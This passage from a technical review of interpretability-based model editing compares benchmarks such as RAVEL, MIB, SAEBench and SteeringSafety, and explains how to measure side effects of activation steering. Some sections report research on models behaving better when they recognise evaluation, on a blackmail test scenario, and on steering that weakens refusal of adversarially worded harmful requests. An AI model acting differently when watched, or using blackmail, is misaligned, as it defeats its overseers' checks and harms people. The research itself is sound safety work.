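| Subspace patch | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Everything moves | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No edit | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A Disentangle score of 0.5 is no better than the score for making no edit. Two edits with the same score can also have opposite faults, so a developer needs to see the Cause and Isolation scores separately.

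### What the first comparison found

Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, a 2023 model. The first two columns of numbers give Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over all entity types, on entities or question wordings held out of training. The last two give the results for the country attribute of held-out cities.

| Edit | New entities | New wordings | Country: Cause | Country: Isolation |
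|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| Chosen coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| DAS trained to protect other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

The unedited model answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so making no edit would score about 48. The SAE edits scored about the same on average, but some of them did change the model's answers. Their Cause score was 70.0 for a city's country but only 5.0 for its language, where their Isolation score was 91.8. The latents that the classifier picked for language evidently had little influence on the answer.

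Replacing the whole vector did worse than making no edit. This replacement is the same whichever attribute the tester is targeting, so its average Cause and Isolation scores add up to the share of answers that match either entity. The total was 81%, so at least about a fifth of the answers matched neither entity. Some of the damage was therefore plain error rather than a transfer of unwanted attributes.

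Training the edit to preserve the other attributes reduced side effects the most. For a city's country, it raised Isolation from 30.1 to 82.7 but lowered Cause from 83.8 to 65.6. For verbs, it produced an edit that mostly did nothing. Ordinary DAS changed a verb's past tense in 92.0% of cases, with an Isolation score of 11.9. Protecting the other attributes raised Isolation to 88.4 but lowered Cause to 1.2, because training yielded almost no way to change a verb's past tense without also changing something else, such as its third-person form.

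The size of the edit matters too. For most methods, changing more dimensions raised Cause and lowered Isolation. Part of the reason is interference. A subspace patch changes the reading of a feature with direction dⱼ by

dⱼ · WᵀW(h′ − h)

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, a share k/d of the squared length of any given direction. That share is 3% for 128 of 4,096 dimensions and half for 2,048, so it is hard to keep a large subspace from overlapping the directions that encode the language. Training for isolation can steer the subspace away from the directions of the other attributes, and the protected version of DAS scored highly while changing about 4% of the dimensions.

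The layer also mattered. With protected DAS, edits to a city's country worked fairly well from layer 8 onwards, but Isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The model may not yet have separated the attributes in early layers.

### Newer models and better SAEs

Later benchmarks repeated the comparison with newer models and with SAEs that other teams had trained on far more data. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used RAVEL's cities with three attributes. The edit should change the answers to half of the questions and leave the others unchanged, so making no edit again scores about 50%. The table shows the percentage of answers that were as expected at each method's best layer.

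| Edit | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Chosen coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents were no better units than the ordinary coordinates of the vector. In Gemma, the SAE edit for a city's country did no better than replacing the whole vector. The team chose latents and coordinates with the same kind of trained mask, so a poor selection method can't explain this result, though it might explain the SAEs' weak results in the Llama2 experiment. DAS had an advantage over both because it could learn directions that fit the attribute, whereas the masks could only choose among existing units.

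Some SAEs are better editing tools than others. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and ran eight tests on them, including RAVEL. For that test they trained a mask on 7,000 examples, rewarding it for changing the target attribute on half of them and for preserving the other attributes on the rest. To show what is possible with supervision, they also trained a mask and DAS together, which reached a Disentangle score of 0.87. This is well above the 60.1% from Llama2-7B, but they tested only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. They left out verbs, latitude and longitude, the last two of which are hard to separate.

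Matryoshka SAEs performed best on RAVEL. They are trained with nested dictionaries so that broad concepts keep their own latents alongside narrow ones. They were slightly worse than some other designs at reconstructing activations, which is what most SAE research tries to improve. A developer who chose an SAE on that measure could therefore end up with a worse tool for editing.

Most SAE designs other than Matryoshka became worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split concepts into fragments. SAE training favours using few latents at a time, and every text about India is also about Asia. An SAE can therefore activate one latent instead of two on text about India if it learns one latent for India and another for Asia except India. Editing the Asia latent would then work on text about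 Tokyo but not on text about Mumbai.

RAVEL scores also tended to be higher for SAEs with more than 400 latents active at once, although researchers usually aim for 20 to 200. The team guesses that a tighter limit forces several concepts into one latent, much as some latents blend two senses of a word.

Before putting the edited vector back into the model, researchers often add the SAE's reconstruction error to it, so that only the chosen latents change. Karvonen and colleagues left the error out. On RAVEL, adding it frequently lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02, perhaps because the error still contained information about the original city.

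An edit can score well on RAVEL without finding every latent for an attribute, because strongly changing a few can be enough to alter the answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added tests that set latents to zero. One test uses a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The tester removes the gender latents and checks whether the classifier then relies on evidence about the job instead. Any gender latents left in place would preserve the bias. RAVEL is about replacing an attribute, so this test is closer to what a developer needs when removing a concept.

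*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. Its SAE had a Disentangle score of 0.62 and a Cause score of 0.6, about double the Cause score of other SAEs with similar numbers of active latents. All the SAEs in this comparison were trained on only 250,000 activations, while those in SAEBench were trained on 500 million tokens. This suggests that the design learns efficiently from little data, but doesn't show whether it would beat a fully trained Matryoshka SAE.

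### Patches that work through an unused pathway

A subspace patch can produce the intended answer even if the model never uses that subspace to compute it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

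The unit h₁ follows the input but has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the signal. Patching h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 makes the network output 5, as one would expect. But a patch along v = (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't touch h₃, works just as well. The reading along v is 0.71 for the input 1 and 3.54 for the input 5, so the patch adds 2.83v:

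(1, 0, 1) + 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch's information about the input comes from h₁, and its effect on the output comes through h₂, which now has a value it never takes in a normal run. This is an example of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe.

The hidden layers of MLP blocks have many dimensions that such patches could use. In GPT-2 small, a block's hidden layer has 3,072 neurons, but the block's output has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no effect on the output, and some of them may still vary with the input.

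Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the indirect object task. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP block, and another in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP block. The table shows the results of patching these directions between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

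| Part patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect on the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

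Patching one direction in the hidden layer had a large effect, although patching the whole layer slightly helped the right answer. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the rest of the model. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the corresponding test, which still produced a reduction of 127.5%. They conclude that patching the hidden-layer direction created a signal that the model doesn't normally produce, and that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

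They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, and showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit of the kind ROME makes. This could explain an earlier finding that these edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where knowledge is stored in the model.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a faithful direction will often include some of that variation. Their example is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues consider correct. The test removes the part of this direction that doesn't affect later layers, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this vector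 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so the test rejects the correct direction.

The 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a patch along the line that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. The output is then 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), because the network has a single output and both remainders lie on the same line. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify the illusion in this small network, so the example gives neither side much support. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

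The objections to the GPT-2 results are stronger. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find any structure, since the model gets about 92% of the sentences right. The logit difference can fall by half without any change a user would notice, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that measuring accuracy misses components that each carry only part of a signal. For the experiments on facts, Wu and colleagues object that each direction came from a single pair of facts, so DAS may learn only to return the other prompt's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others, as RAVEL does.

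Their own experiments show the same contrast as the table. A DAS direction switched about 70% of answers in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP block. No direction within a single attention head of layer 8 switched any answers, and using the two most important heads together switched less than 20%. Information about the order of the names was spread over many heads, so searching one head at a time would have missed it.

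The two teams disagree mainly about what such a patch explains. If the aim is to change behaviour, the target effect is real whichever pathway produces it, but a pathway that is normally inactive may have unobserved side effects. A developer can check for such a pathway by patching the whole component. If that does nothing but patching one direction inside it produces the target effect, the direction may be acting through a normally inactive pathway.

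### Side effects and logical consequences

An edit succeeds on RAVEL if the model then outputs that Paris is in Japan and that its people speak French. People in a Japanese city would normally speak Japanese, so the same output could count as a failure on *RippleEdits*, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that tests whether an edited fact has the consequences it should. According to Makelov and colleagues, earlier work found that editing one fact often fails to change the facts that follow from it.

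Which answer is right depends on the change that the tester has in mind, and "Paris is in Japan" could mean at least two things:

| Question about Paris | Japan has just taken over the city | The city has always been Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | Japanese |
| Latitude | 49 | Somewhere in Japan's range, so no single answer |

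RAVEL's scoring treats a change of country as a takeover, in which the city's other attributes stay the same. If the edit instead meant that the city was located elsewhere, the Isolation score would penalise the model for correctly changing the continent too. Huang and colleagues note that a country determines a continent but not the reverse, so editing the country has consequences that editing the continent doesn't. Some attributes are also linked by how their answers are written. RAVEL usually writes time zones in the form "Asia/Shanghai", which begins with the continent, and when the team edited a city's continent with DAS, the time zone changed in 62% of cases.

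Country and language were among the hardest attributes to separate in Llama2-7B for all five methods that used labelled examples. Huang and colleagues describe the resulting changes as ripple effects that seem unavoidable. A patch from Tokyo into Paris may carry over the language along with the country, which would be spill, or it may carry over only the country, from which later layers infer the language. The model would answer Japanese in both cases.

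A tester could distinguish a language copied by the patch from one the model inferred by using a source city whose language is unusual for its country. Suppose the patch copies Montreal's country into the model's representation of Tokyo, and the model then outputs that Tokyo is in Canada. If it also gives French as the local language, the patch probably copied the language from Montreal. If it gives English, the model more likely inferred the language from the new country. Editing a smaller or better-chosen subspace might prevent the French answer but not the English one, which a developer may want anyway.

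In MIB, the tester settles the expected answers before the experiment by writing a small program, called a causal model, that states which quantities the network is supposed to compute and how each depends on the others. Changing a quantity in the program gives the answer the network should produce after the corresponding patch. For example, 17 + 25 involves carrying a one, but 30 + 47 doesn't. If a patch replaces only the first sum's carry with the second's, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Even DAS matched such predictions at most 35% of the time in Gemma and 65% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a separate quantity for the carry, or may not store it in a linear subspace. A failed edit can therefore mean that the program describes the network incorrectly, rather than that the edit was too crude.

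MIB's program for cities stores country, continent and language independently, so any change of language after an edit to the country counts as an error. A tester who wants to know what would follow if a city had always been Japanese would add one rule that derives the continent from the country and another that supplies the country's usual language. Each question then falls into one of three groups before the first run: the answer should change to a stated value, it should stay the same, or the program doesn't determine it, as with latitude. Including enough questions from the first two groups prevents an edit that changes everything or nothing from scoring well. It also helps to record answers that match neither the old value nor the expected new one, since these are errors however the edit is interpreted.

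Suppose the edited model says that Paris is in Japan, that it is in Europe, and that its people speak Japanese. The language is wrong if the edit means that Japan has just taken over the city, while the continent is wrong if it means that the city has always been Japanese. Either way, two of the three answers are correct, and a tester who chose an interpretation after seeing the results could excuse whichever error mattered less.

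## Measuring side effects on other behaviours and abilities

RAVEL's Cause and Isolation scores cover a short, fixed list of attributes, so a tester knows in advance which ones should stay the same when an edit changes a city's country. A developer who changes a model's behaviour has no such list. Steering a model away from advice on poisons could also affect its first-aid advice, chess play or politeness. The developer can't test everything, so has to decide which tests to run and what to compare the results with.

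### A test plan

The tests fall into four groups, which the developer can work through in this order:

| Order | What to measure | In the poisons example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target behaviour, on questions that played no part in making the edit | How often the model gives advice on poisons |
| 2 | Closely related behaviours that should stay the same | First aid after poisoning, safe doses of medicines, identifying edible mushrooms |
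| 3 | General abilities | Fluency, general knowledge, maths, chess |
| 4 | The first two groups again, with changed inputs | The same questions in another language, late in a long conversation, or from a user who is trying to get around the edit |

The effect on the target behaviour should be measured first, because an edit that does nothing has no side effects to find. Researchers also have to run every test on the unedited model for comparison, and it helps to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable.

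Published work has mostly focused on the third group. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested fluency or general ability, two tested related behaviours, and none tested whether related behaviours survived a change of input.

It can be hard to guess which related behaviours an intervention will change. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Someone steering an assistant to be more cheerful would probably not think to check whether it deletes files. A broad set of quick tests is therefore useful alongside tests for the few side effects that the developer can predict.

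To interpret a side effect, a developer needs scores from the unedited model and from the edited model at several intervention strengths. The developer also needs scores for random changes to the activations of the same size, scores from prompting the model to change its behaviour in the same way, and an estimate of the noise.

### Sweeping the strength

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early and influential study of this kind. The researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents. Most of the features concerned social bias or politics, though a few, such as one for Asian food, did not. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

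Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects used to measure general ability, was highest at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that. A test of medical questions gave a similar range. The range was also about the same for all 29 features, whatever their subject, which suggests that the damage outside it came mainly from the steering strength.

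The text also deteriorated. With the gender-bias feature at strength 5, the model completed a sentence about a nurse with "she" and added a comment on pronouns and the history of the profession. At strength 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

But other side effects still occurred within the range that preserved general knowledge, and MMLU alone would not have revealed them. Between −5 and 5, the gender-bias feature raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed that share by only 3.9 points.

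Anthropic chose and labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and notes that this doesn't guarantee a matching effect on the output. Labels can also mislead when the behaviour moves in the expected direction. Steering with a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. But a model choosing at random between two options would also score 50%. A tester could check for random answering by asking the same question several times with the options in a different order, since random answers would be inconsistent.

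### Comparing steering with a prompt

Some side effects would occur whatever method a developer used to change the behaviour, because the model associates one opinion with another. Prompting the model to make the same change helps to identify them. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave the same model short instructions to take a position on abortion or immigration, and measured its answers on both topics.

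The table compares these prompts with the abortion feature. For the prompts, each change is the difference between the results of an instruction on one side of the issue and those of its counterpart on the other. The last column shows the change on the other topic divided by the change on the targeted topic.

| Intervention | Change on its own topic (points) | Change on the other topic (points) | Ratio |
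|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion feature, from −5 to 5 | 50 | 21.6 | 0.43 |
| Moderate prompts on abortion | 70.2 | 35.2 | 0.50 |
| Strongly worded prompts on abortion | 55.0 | 7.6 | 0.14 |
| Moderate prompts on immigration | 47.6 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| Strongly worded prompts on immigration | 48.8 | 12.3 | 0.25 |

Relative to their main effect, the moderate prompts spilled over at least as much as the feature did. This makes the surprising result for immigration look less like a fault of steering and more like an association between the two opinions in the model. However, the strongly worded prompts spilled over much less, so the comparison depends on which prompts the tester writes. Durmus and colleagues tried only five prompts per topic and do not conclude which method is more specific in general.

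A prompt can harm general abilities much less than steering activations does. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a written request such as "be funny" into changes to several SAE features. They applied 14 such requests to two Llama models as the models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. Another language model scored each answer out of 5 for how well it followed the request and out of 5 for coherence.

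| | 8B: behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy | 70B: behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Steering | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Prompt and steering | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Compared with prompting, steering lowered accuracy by an average of 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. Some cases were much worse. For example, steering the smaller model towards an educational and accessible style reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Some of the loss may come from formatting errors, because the team marked answers without the required tag as wrong.

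Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best overall balance. Yet in the larger model the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02, so it had little effect of any kind on average. One reason is that the answers already met some of the requests, such as being professional, without the prompt. A fairer comparison would weaken the steering until it changed the behaviour as much as the prompt did, and then compare accuracy. Auto Steer sets its own strength, so this experiment can't show how much accuracy would have been lost with weaker steering.

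In the smaller model, combining the two methods worked better than steering alone on all three measures. A developer who has decided to steer may therefore benefit from adding a prompt.

The experiment also shows that fluency is a poor substitute for a test of ability. Coherent answers were more often right, but the correlation between coherence and correctness scores was only about 0.3 in both models.

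### Random and unrelated directions

Adding a random vector helps separate the effect of the steering vector's direction from the effect of the size of the change, as size-matched controls do for ablation. The tester scales the random vector to the same length as the steering vector and adds it at the same layer and token positions.

One random direction isn't enough, because their effects vary. Suppose steering away from poisons lowers the share of chess puzzles the model solves by 6 points, and the tester tries 19 random directions. A simple way to compare them is

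p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as much damage) / (1 + number of random directions)

If all 19 random directions lower the score by less than 6 points, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If ten of them lower it by 6 points or more, p is 11/20, and the damage probably has little to do with poisons. With only five random directions, p can't fall below 1/6, even if none of them lowers the score.

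Random directions are a lenient control because in a large model they hardly overlap with most features, while a steering vector made from real text probably overlaps with many features that the model uses. A stricter control is a vector for an unrelated concept, made by the same method and scaled to the same length.

*Tim Hua's Shortform* recounts that Anthropic researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became increasingly aware of being evaluated during the later stages of training. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) therefore describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, and reports the effects on two kinds of alignment test. If a model behaves worse after such an intervention, its awareness of the test may have been improving its behaviour.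 But the intervention may also have disturbed its behaviour in some other way, so controls are needed to distinguish these explanations.

A replication on GLM-5, a model with downloadable weights, suggests that this is a real problem. According to a second-hand account on gentic.news, a vector about the placement of shelves changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario as much as a vector about evaluations did. The site concludes that unrelated vectors can't serve as a neutral baseline. One could equally say that the control worked, because it removed the reason to credit the effect to evaluation awareness. A random direction might have had no effect, which would have left the researchers with the wrong explanation.

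### Many behaviours at once

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. The current version of the benchmark uses 18 datasets to cover nine kinds of behaviour. The team steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards one goal at a time and measured all the other behaviours.

The team tried five steering methods for each of five goals. One goal was to make the model refuse less often, which tests how robust its safety training is. Two were to keep it from hallucinating, either by contradicting a supplied text or by making unsupported claims. The last two were to reduce bias, either in relying on stereotypes or in agreeing with toxic statements. Three of the methods take their direction from a difference of means, and two use the direction along which the activations vary most. Two of the five methods remove the direction from the activations,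 and the other three add it.

Two scores summarise each combination of method, model and goal. With every result as a share between 0 and 1,

effectiveness = average of (steered − unsteered) / (1 − unsteered), over the datasets for the goal

entanglement = √(average of (steered − unsteered)²), over all the other datasets

Entanglement is a root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight but can't show how the changes are distributed. Suppose three edits produce these changes, in percentage points, on four tests:

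| Edit | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Entanglement | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | √(400/4) = 10 | 20 |
| B | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | √(400/4) = 10 | 10 |
| C | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | √(400/4) = 10 | 10 |

Edits A, B and C have the same score, even though A ruins one behaviour, B makes all four somewhat worse, and C improves all four. The score also depends on which tests the benchmark includes. Adding 12 tests that edit A doesn't affect would halve its entanglement to √(400/16) = 5. A developer should therefore look at the individual results, which Siu and colleagues also publish.

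Steering changed refusal most effectively. The best methods closed more than half of the gap to the maximum in two of the three models. Bias steering never closed more than 20%, perhaps because the models already scored well, and the results for hallucination varied widely between models. The side effects were uneven too:

| Behaviour tested | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Social behaviour (flattery, favouring brands, describing itself as human-like, prolonging conversations) | The most vulnerable group, with losses of up to 76 points |
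| Moral judgement | Losses of up to 26 points when the goal was to reduce refusal |
| Political views | Shifts from 25 points to the right to 28 points to the left when the goal was to reduce hallucination |
| Agreement with toxic statements | Much worse in Llama when the goal was to reduce refusal, but almost unchanged in Qwen |
| Hallucination | Unpredictable changes in Gemma and Qwen when the goal was to reduce bias |
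| Reasoning | Entanglement below 2 points in every case |

The abstract of *SteeringSafety* on the conference website reports smaller political shifts, of 21 points to the right and 19 to the left. In both versions, the direction depends on the model. Steering the models not to contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma to the left and Llama to the right.

Reasoning questions are among the most common tests of edited models, but steering affected reasoning results the least here. This helps explain how side effects go unnoticed, since a model could pass these tests easily after an edit that made it much more inclined to flatter its users.

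Results for one steering vector don't carry over to another with the same goal. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, two methods worked about equally well, but one also reduced contradictions of a supplied text while the other increased them. The team suggests superposition as a possible cause of such patterns but did not test it.

The team ranks the methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can mislead because effectiveness is measured relative to the room for improvement, while entanglement is not. For example, raising a bias score from 90% to 92% closes 20% of the remaining gap. If every other test also changes by 2 points, the ratio is 20/2 = 10, higher than any in the study, even though the bias score changed no more than the others. This may be why one method has ratios above 7 for bias in two models despite its small effect.

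How the team selected the steering strength also affected the results. By default, they discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter rejected every setting of one method for reducing refusal in Gemma, so that combination has no score. An average that leaves it out makes the method look better than it is for someone who needs it to work on Gemma.

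### The same behaviours with changed inputs

An edit can pass every test on familiar inputs but fail when users phrase things differently. Goyal and Daumé studied this with over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Their example is a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted models to answer such questions while still refusing harmful ones.

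They distinguish three kinds of specificity. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves a closely related behaviour, and robust specificity if it still preserves that related behaviour when the inputs change. Here the related behaviour is refusing harmful requests, and the changed inputs are the same requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards.

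The study tested five steering methods on four models. The table gives the results for the method designed specifically to preserve the refusal of harmful requests. The middle columns show changes in percentage points, and the last two show the share of safe responses to adversarially worded harmful requests.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Adversarial wording: before | After |
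|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +9 | −1 | −3 | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen 7B | +7 | −2 | +5 | 60% | 48% |
| Llama 3B | +28 | +2 | +1 | 92% | 83% |
| Gemma 2B | +9 | 0 | +4 | 60% | 50% |

The edit looks successful on the first three measures, since the model is more helpful, retains its knowledge, and still refuses plain harmful requests. On the last measure, every model became less safe, both with this edit and with the other four methods. The largest drop, from 55% to 25%, was in Llama 8B with one of those other methods.

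Goyal and Daumé chose the strength of each edit by how well it separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and they took those harmful requests from the same collection as the test. This is a sensible way to choose a strength, but it means the test was not fully independent of that choice, so part of the good result on plain requests was to be expected.

Plain harmful requests are also easy to refuse, so the share a model refuses can stay the same after an edit that weakens refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and that a plain harmful request scores 5 while an adversarial version scores 1. An edit that lowers every score by 2 leaves them at 3 and −1. The model still refuses the plain request, although its score has fallen by two fifths, but it now answers the adversarial version.

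The activations fit this account. In the layer that Goyal and Daumé examined, harmful requests in adversarial wording lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly worded harmful ones did. This evidence is only suggestive, because they looked at a two-dimensional projection. If the account is right, a tester could detect the problem earlier by measuring the logit difference between refusing and complying, which would fall before any answer changed.

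Steering for purposes unrelated to refusal can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors made from harmless data, for aims such as truthfulness or better reasoning, weakened models' safety behaviour. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. The researchers steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as openness and sycophancy, and counted unsafe responses to harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses usually changed by less than 15 percentage points with plain requests, but with adversarial wording it rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait.

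The team then compared each steering vector with the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, the cosine between the two explained at least 85% of the variation in how much each vector changed the share of unsafe responses. Vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction made the model less safe, as the interference formula predicts. In the smallest model, the cosine explained only 2% of this variation.

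That prediction is far better than Ong and colleagues', who found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. But judging by the p-values that Li and colleagues report, they had only nine or ten vectors per model, so their very high correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with more vectors.

Their second experiment tests the cause more directly. If v is the steering vector and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, they steered with

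v − (v · r) r

which has no overlap with the refusal direction. If the overlap were the whole explanation, steering should no longer have changed the share of unsafe responses. Instead, the average change shrank by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The cosine may also reflect some other difference between the vectors that matters more. Overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a useful warning sign, but its absence doesn't make a vector safe.

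Steering can raise or lower a model's refusal rate as a side effect. One of the vectors that made a model safer on harmful requests also made it refuse many more harmless ones, so a developer has to test both kinds of request. Li and colleagues also counted incomprehensible responses separately. Otherwise, a model that steering had made incoherent could have seemed safe.

### Error bars

A small change in a score may be noise. Anthropic estimated its model's answers from ten samples per question. If the model picks an option half the time on a question, ten samples give a standard error of √(0.25/10) = 0.16, or 16 points. Averaging over 100 questions would reduce this to 1.6 points, and the difference between two steering strengths would have a standard error of 2.2 points. With that many questions, the abortion feature's 21.6-point effect would be much too large to be noise, but the immigration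 feature's 3.9-point effect could be mostly noise.

Giving both models the same questions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the unedited model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the edited one gets 790. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the drop is 1 point with a margin of error of 3.5. But perhaps 970 questions had the same result both times, 20 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The standard error then depends only on the 30 that changed:

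√30 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0055

The margin of error shrinks to 1.1 points, but the interval still includes zero. It also helps to read the 30 questions, because 20 new mistakes on one subject would matter more than 20 spread across many subjects.

Small test sets are a particular problem for scores like entanglement, because squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Each of the social behaviour tests in *SteeringSafety* has about 110 prompts. Suppose an edit flips a tenth of the answers, with either direction equally likely, so that its true effect is zero. The measured change will still typically be about √(0.1/110) = 0.03, or 3 points, and so will the entanglement. The scores for these behaviours are higher, at 5 to 10 points, but a score of 3 could easily be due to chance.

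Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 18 independent tests and the usual 5% threshold, an edit with no side effects has a 60% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁸) of failing at least one. Siu and colleagues correct their significance tests for this.

A lack of statistical significance doesn't show that a change is harmless. In the over-refusal experiments, two methods lowered Llama 8B's MMLU score by 7 and 8 points, and neither drop was statistically significant. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 2 points couldn't approve either edit on that evidence. To approve one, they would need to test the model on enough questions to show that the loss is within that limit.

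Measuring rare failures requires very large tests. If an edited model responds safely to all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a million similar requests would produce nearly 30,000 failures.

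## Reducing side effects

A developer who finds a side effect can always weaken the edit, but the interference formula implies that halving the edit's strength halves the target effect along with the side effect. A useful remedy has to reduce side effects proportionally more than the target effect.

### Choosing where to edit

An obvious rule to draw from patching is to edit the part of the model where restoring an activation restored the behaviour. Meng and colleagues followed this rule when they used causal tracing to choose a layer for ROME, their weight-editing method. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested it on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, then used ROME to write in a false answer at one layer at a time. They measured how much each edit raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible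 rise.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing also didn't predict whether an edit to one subject, such as Paris, would have the side effect of changing facts about similar subjects, such as Marseille.

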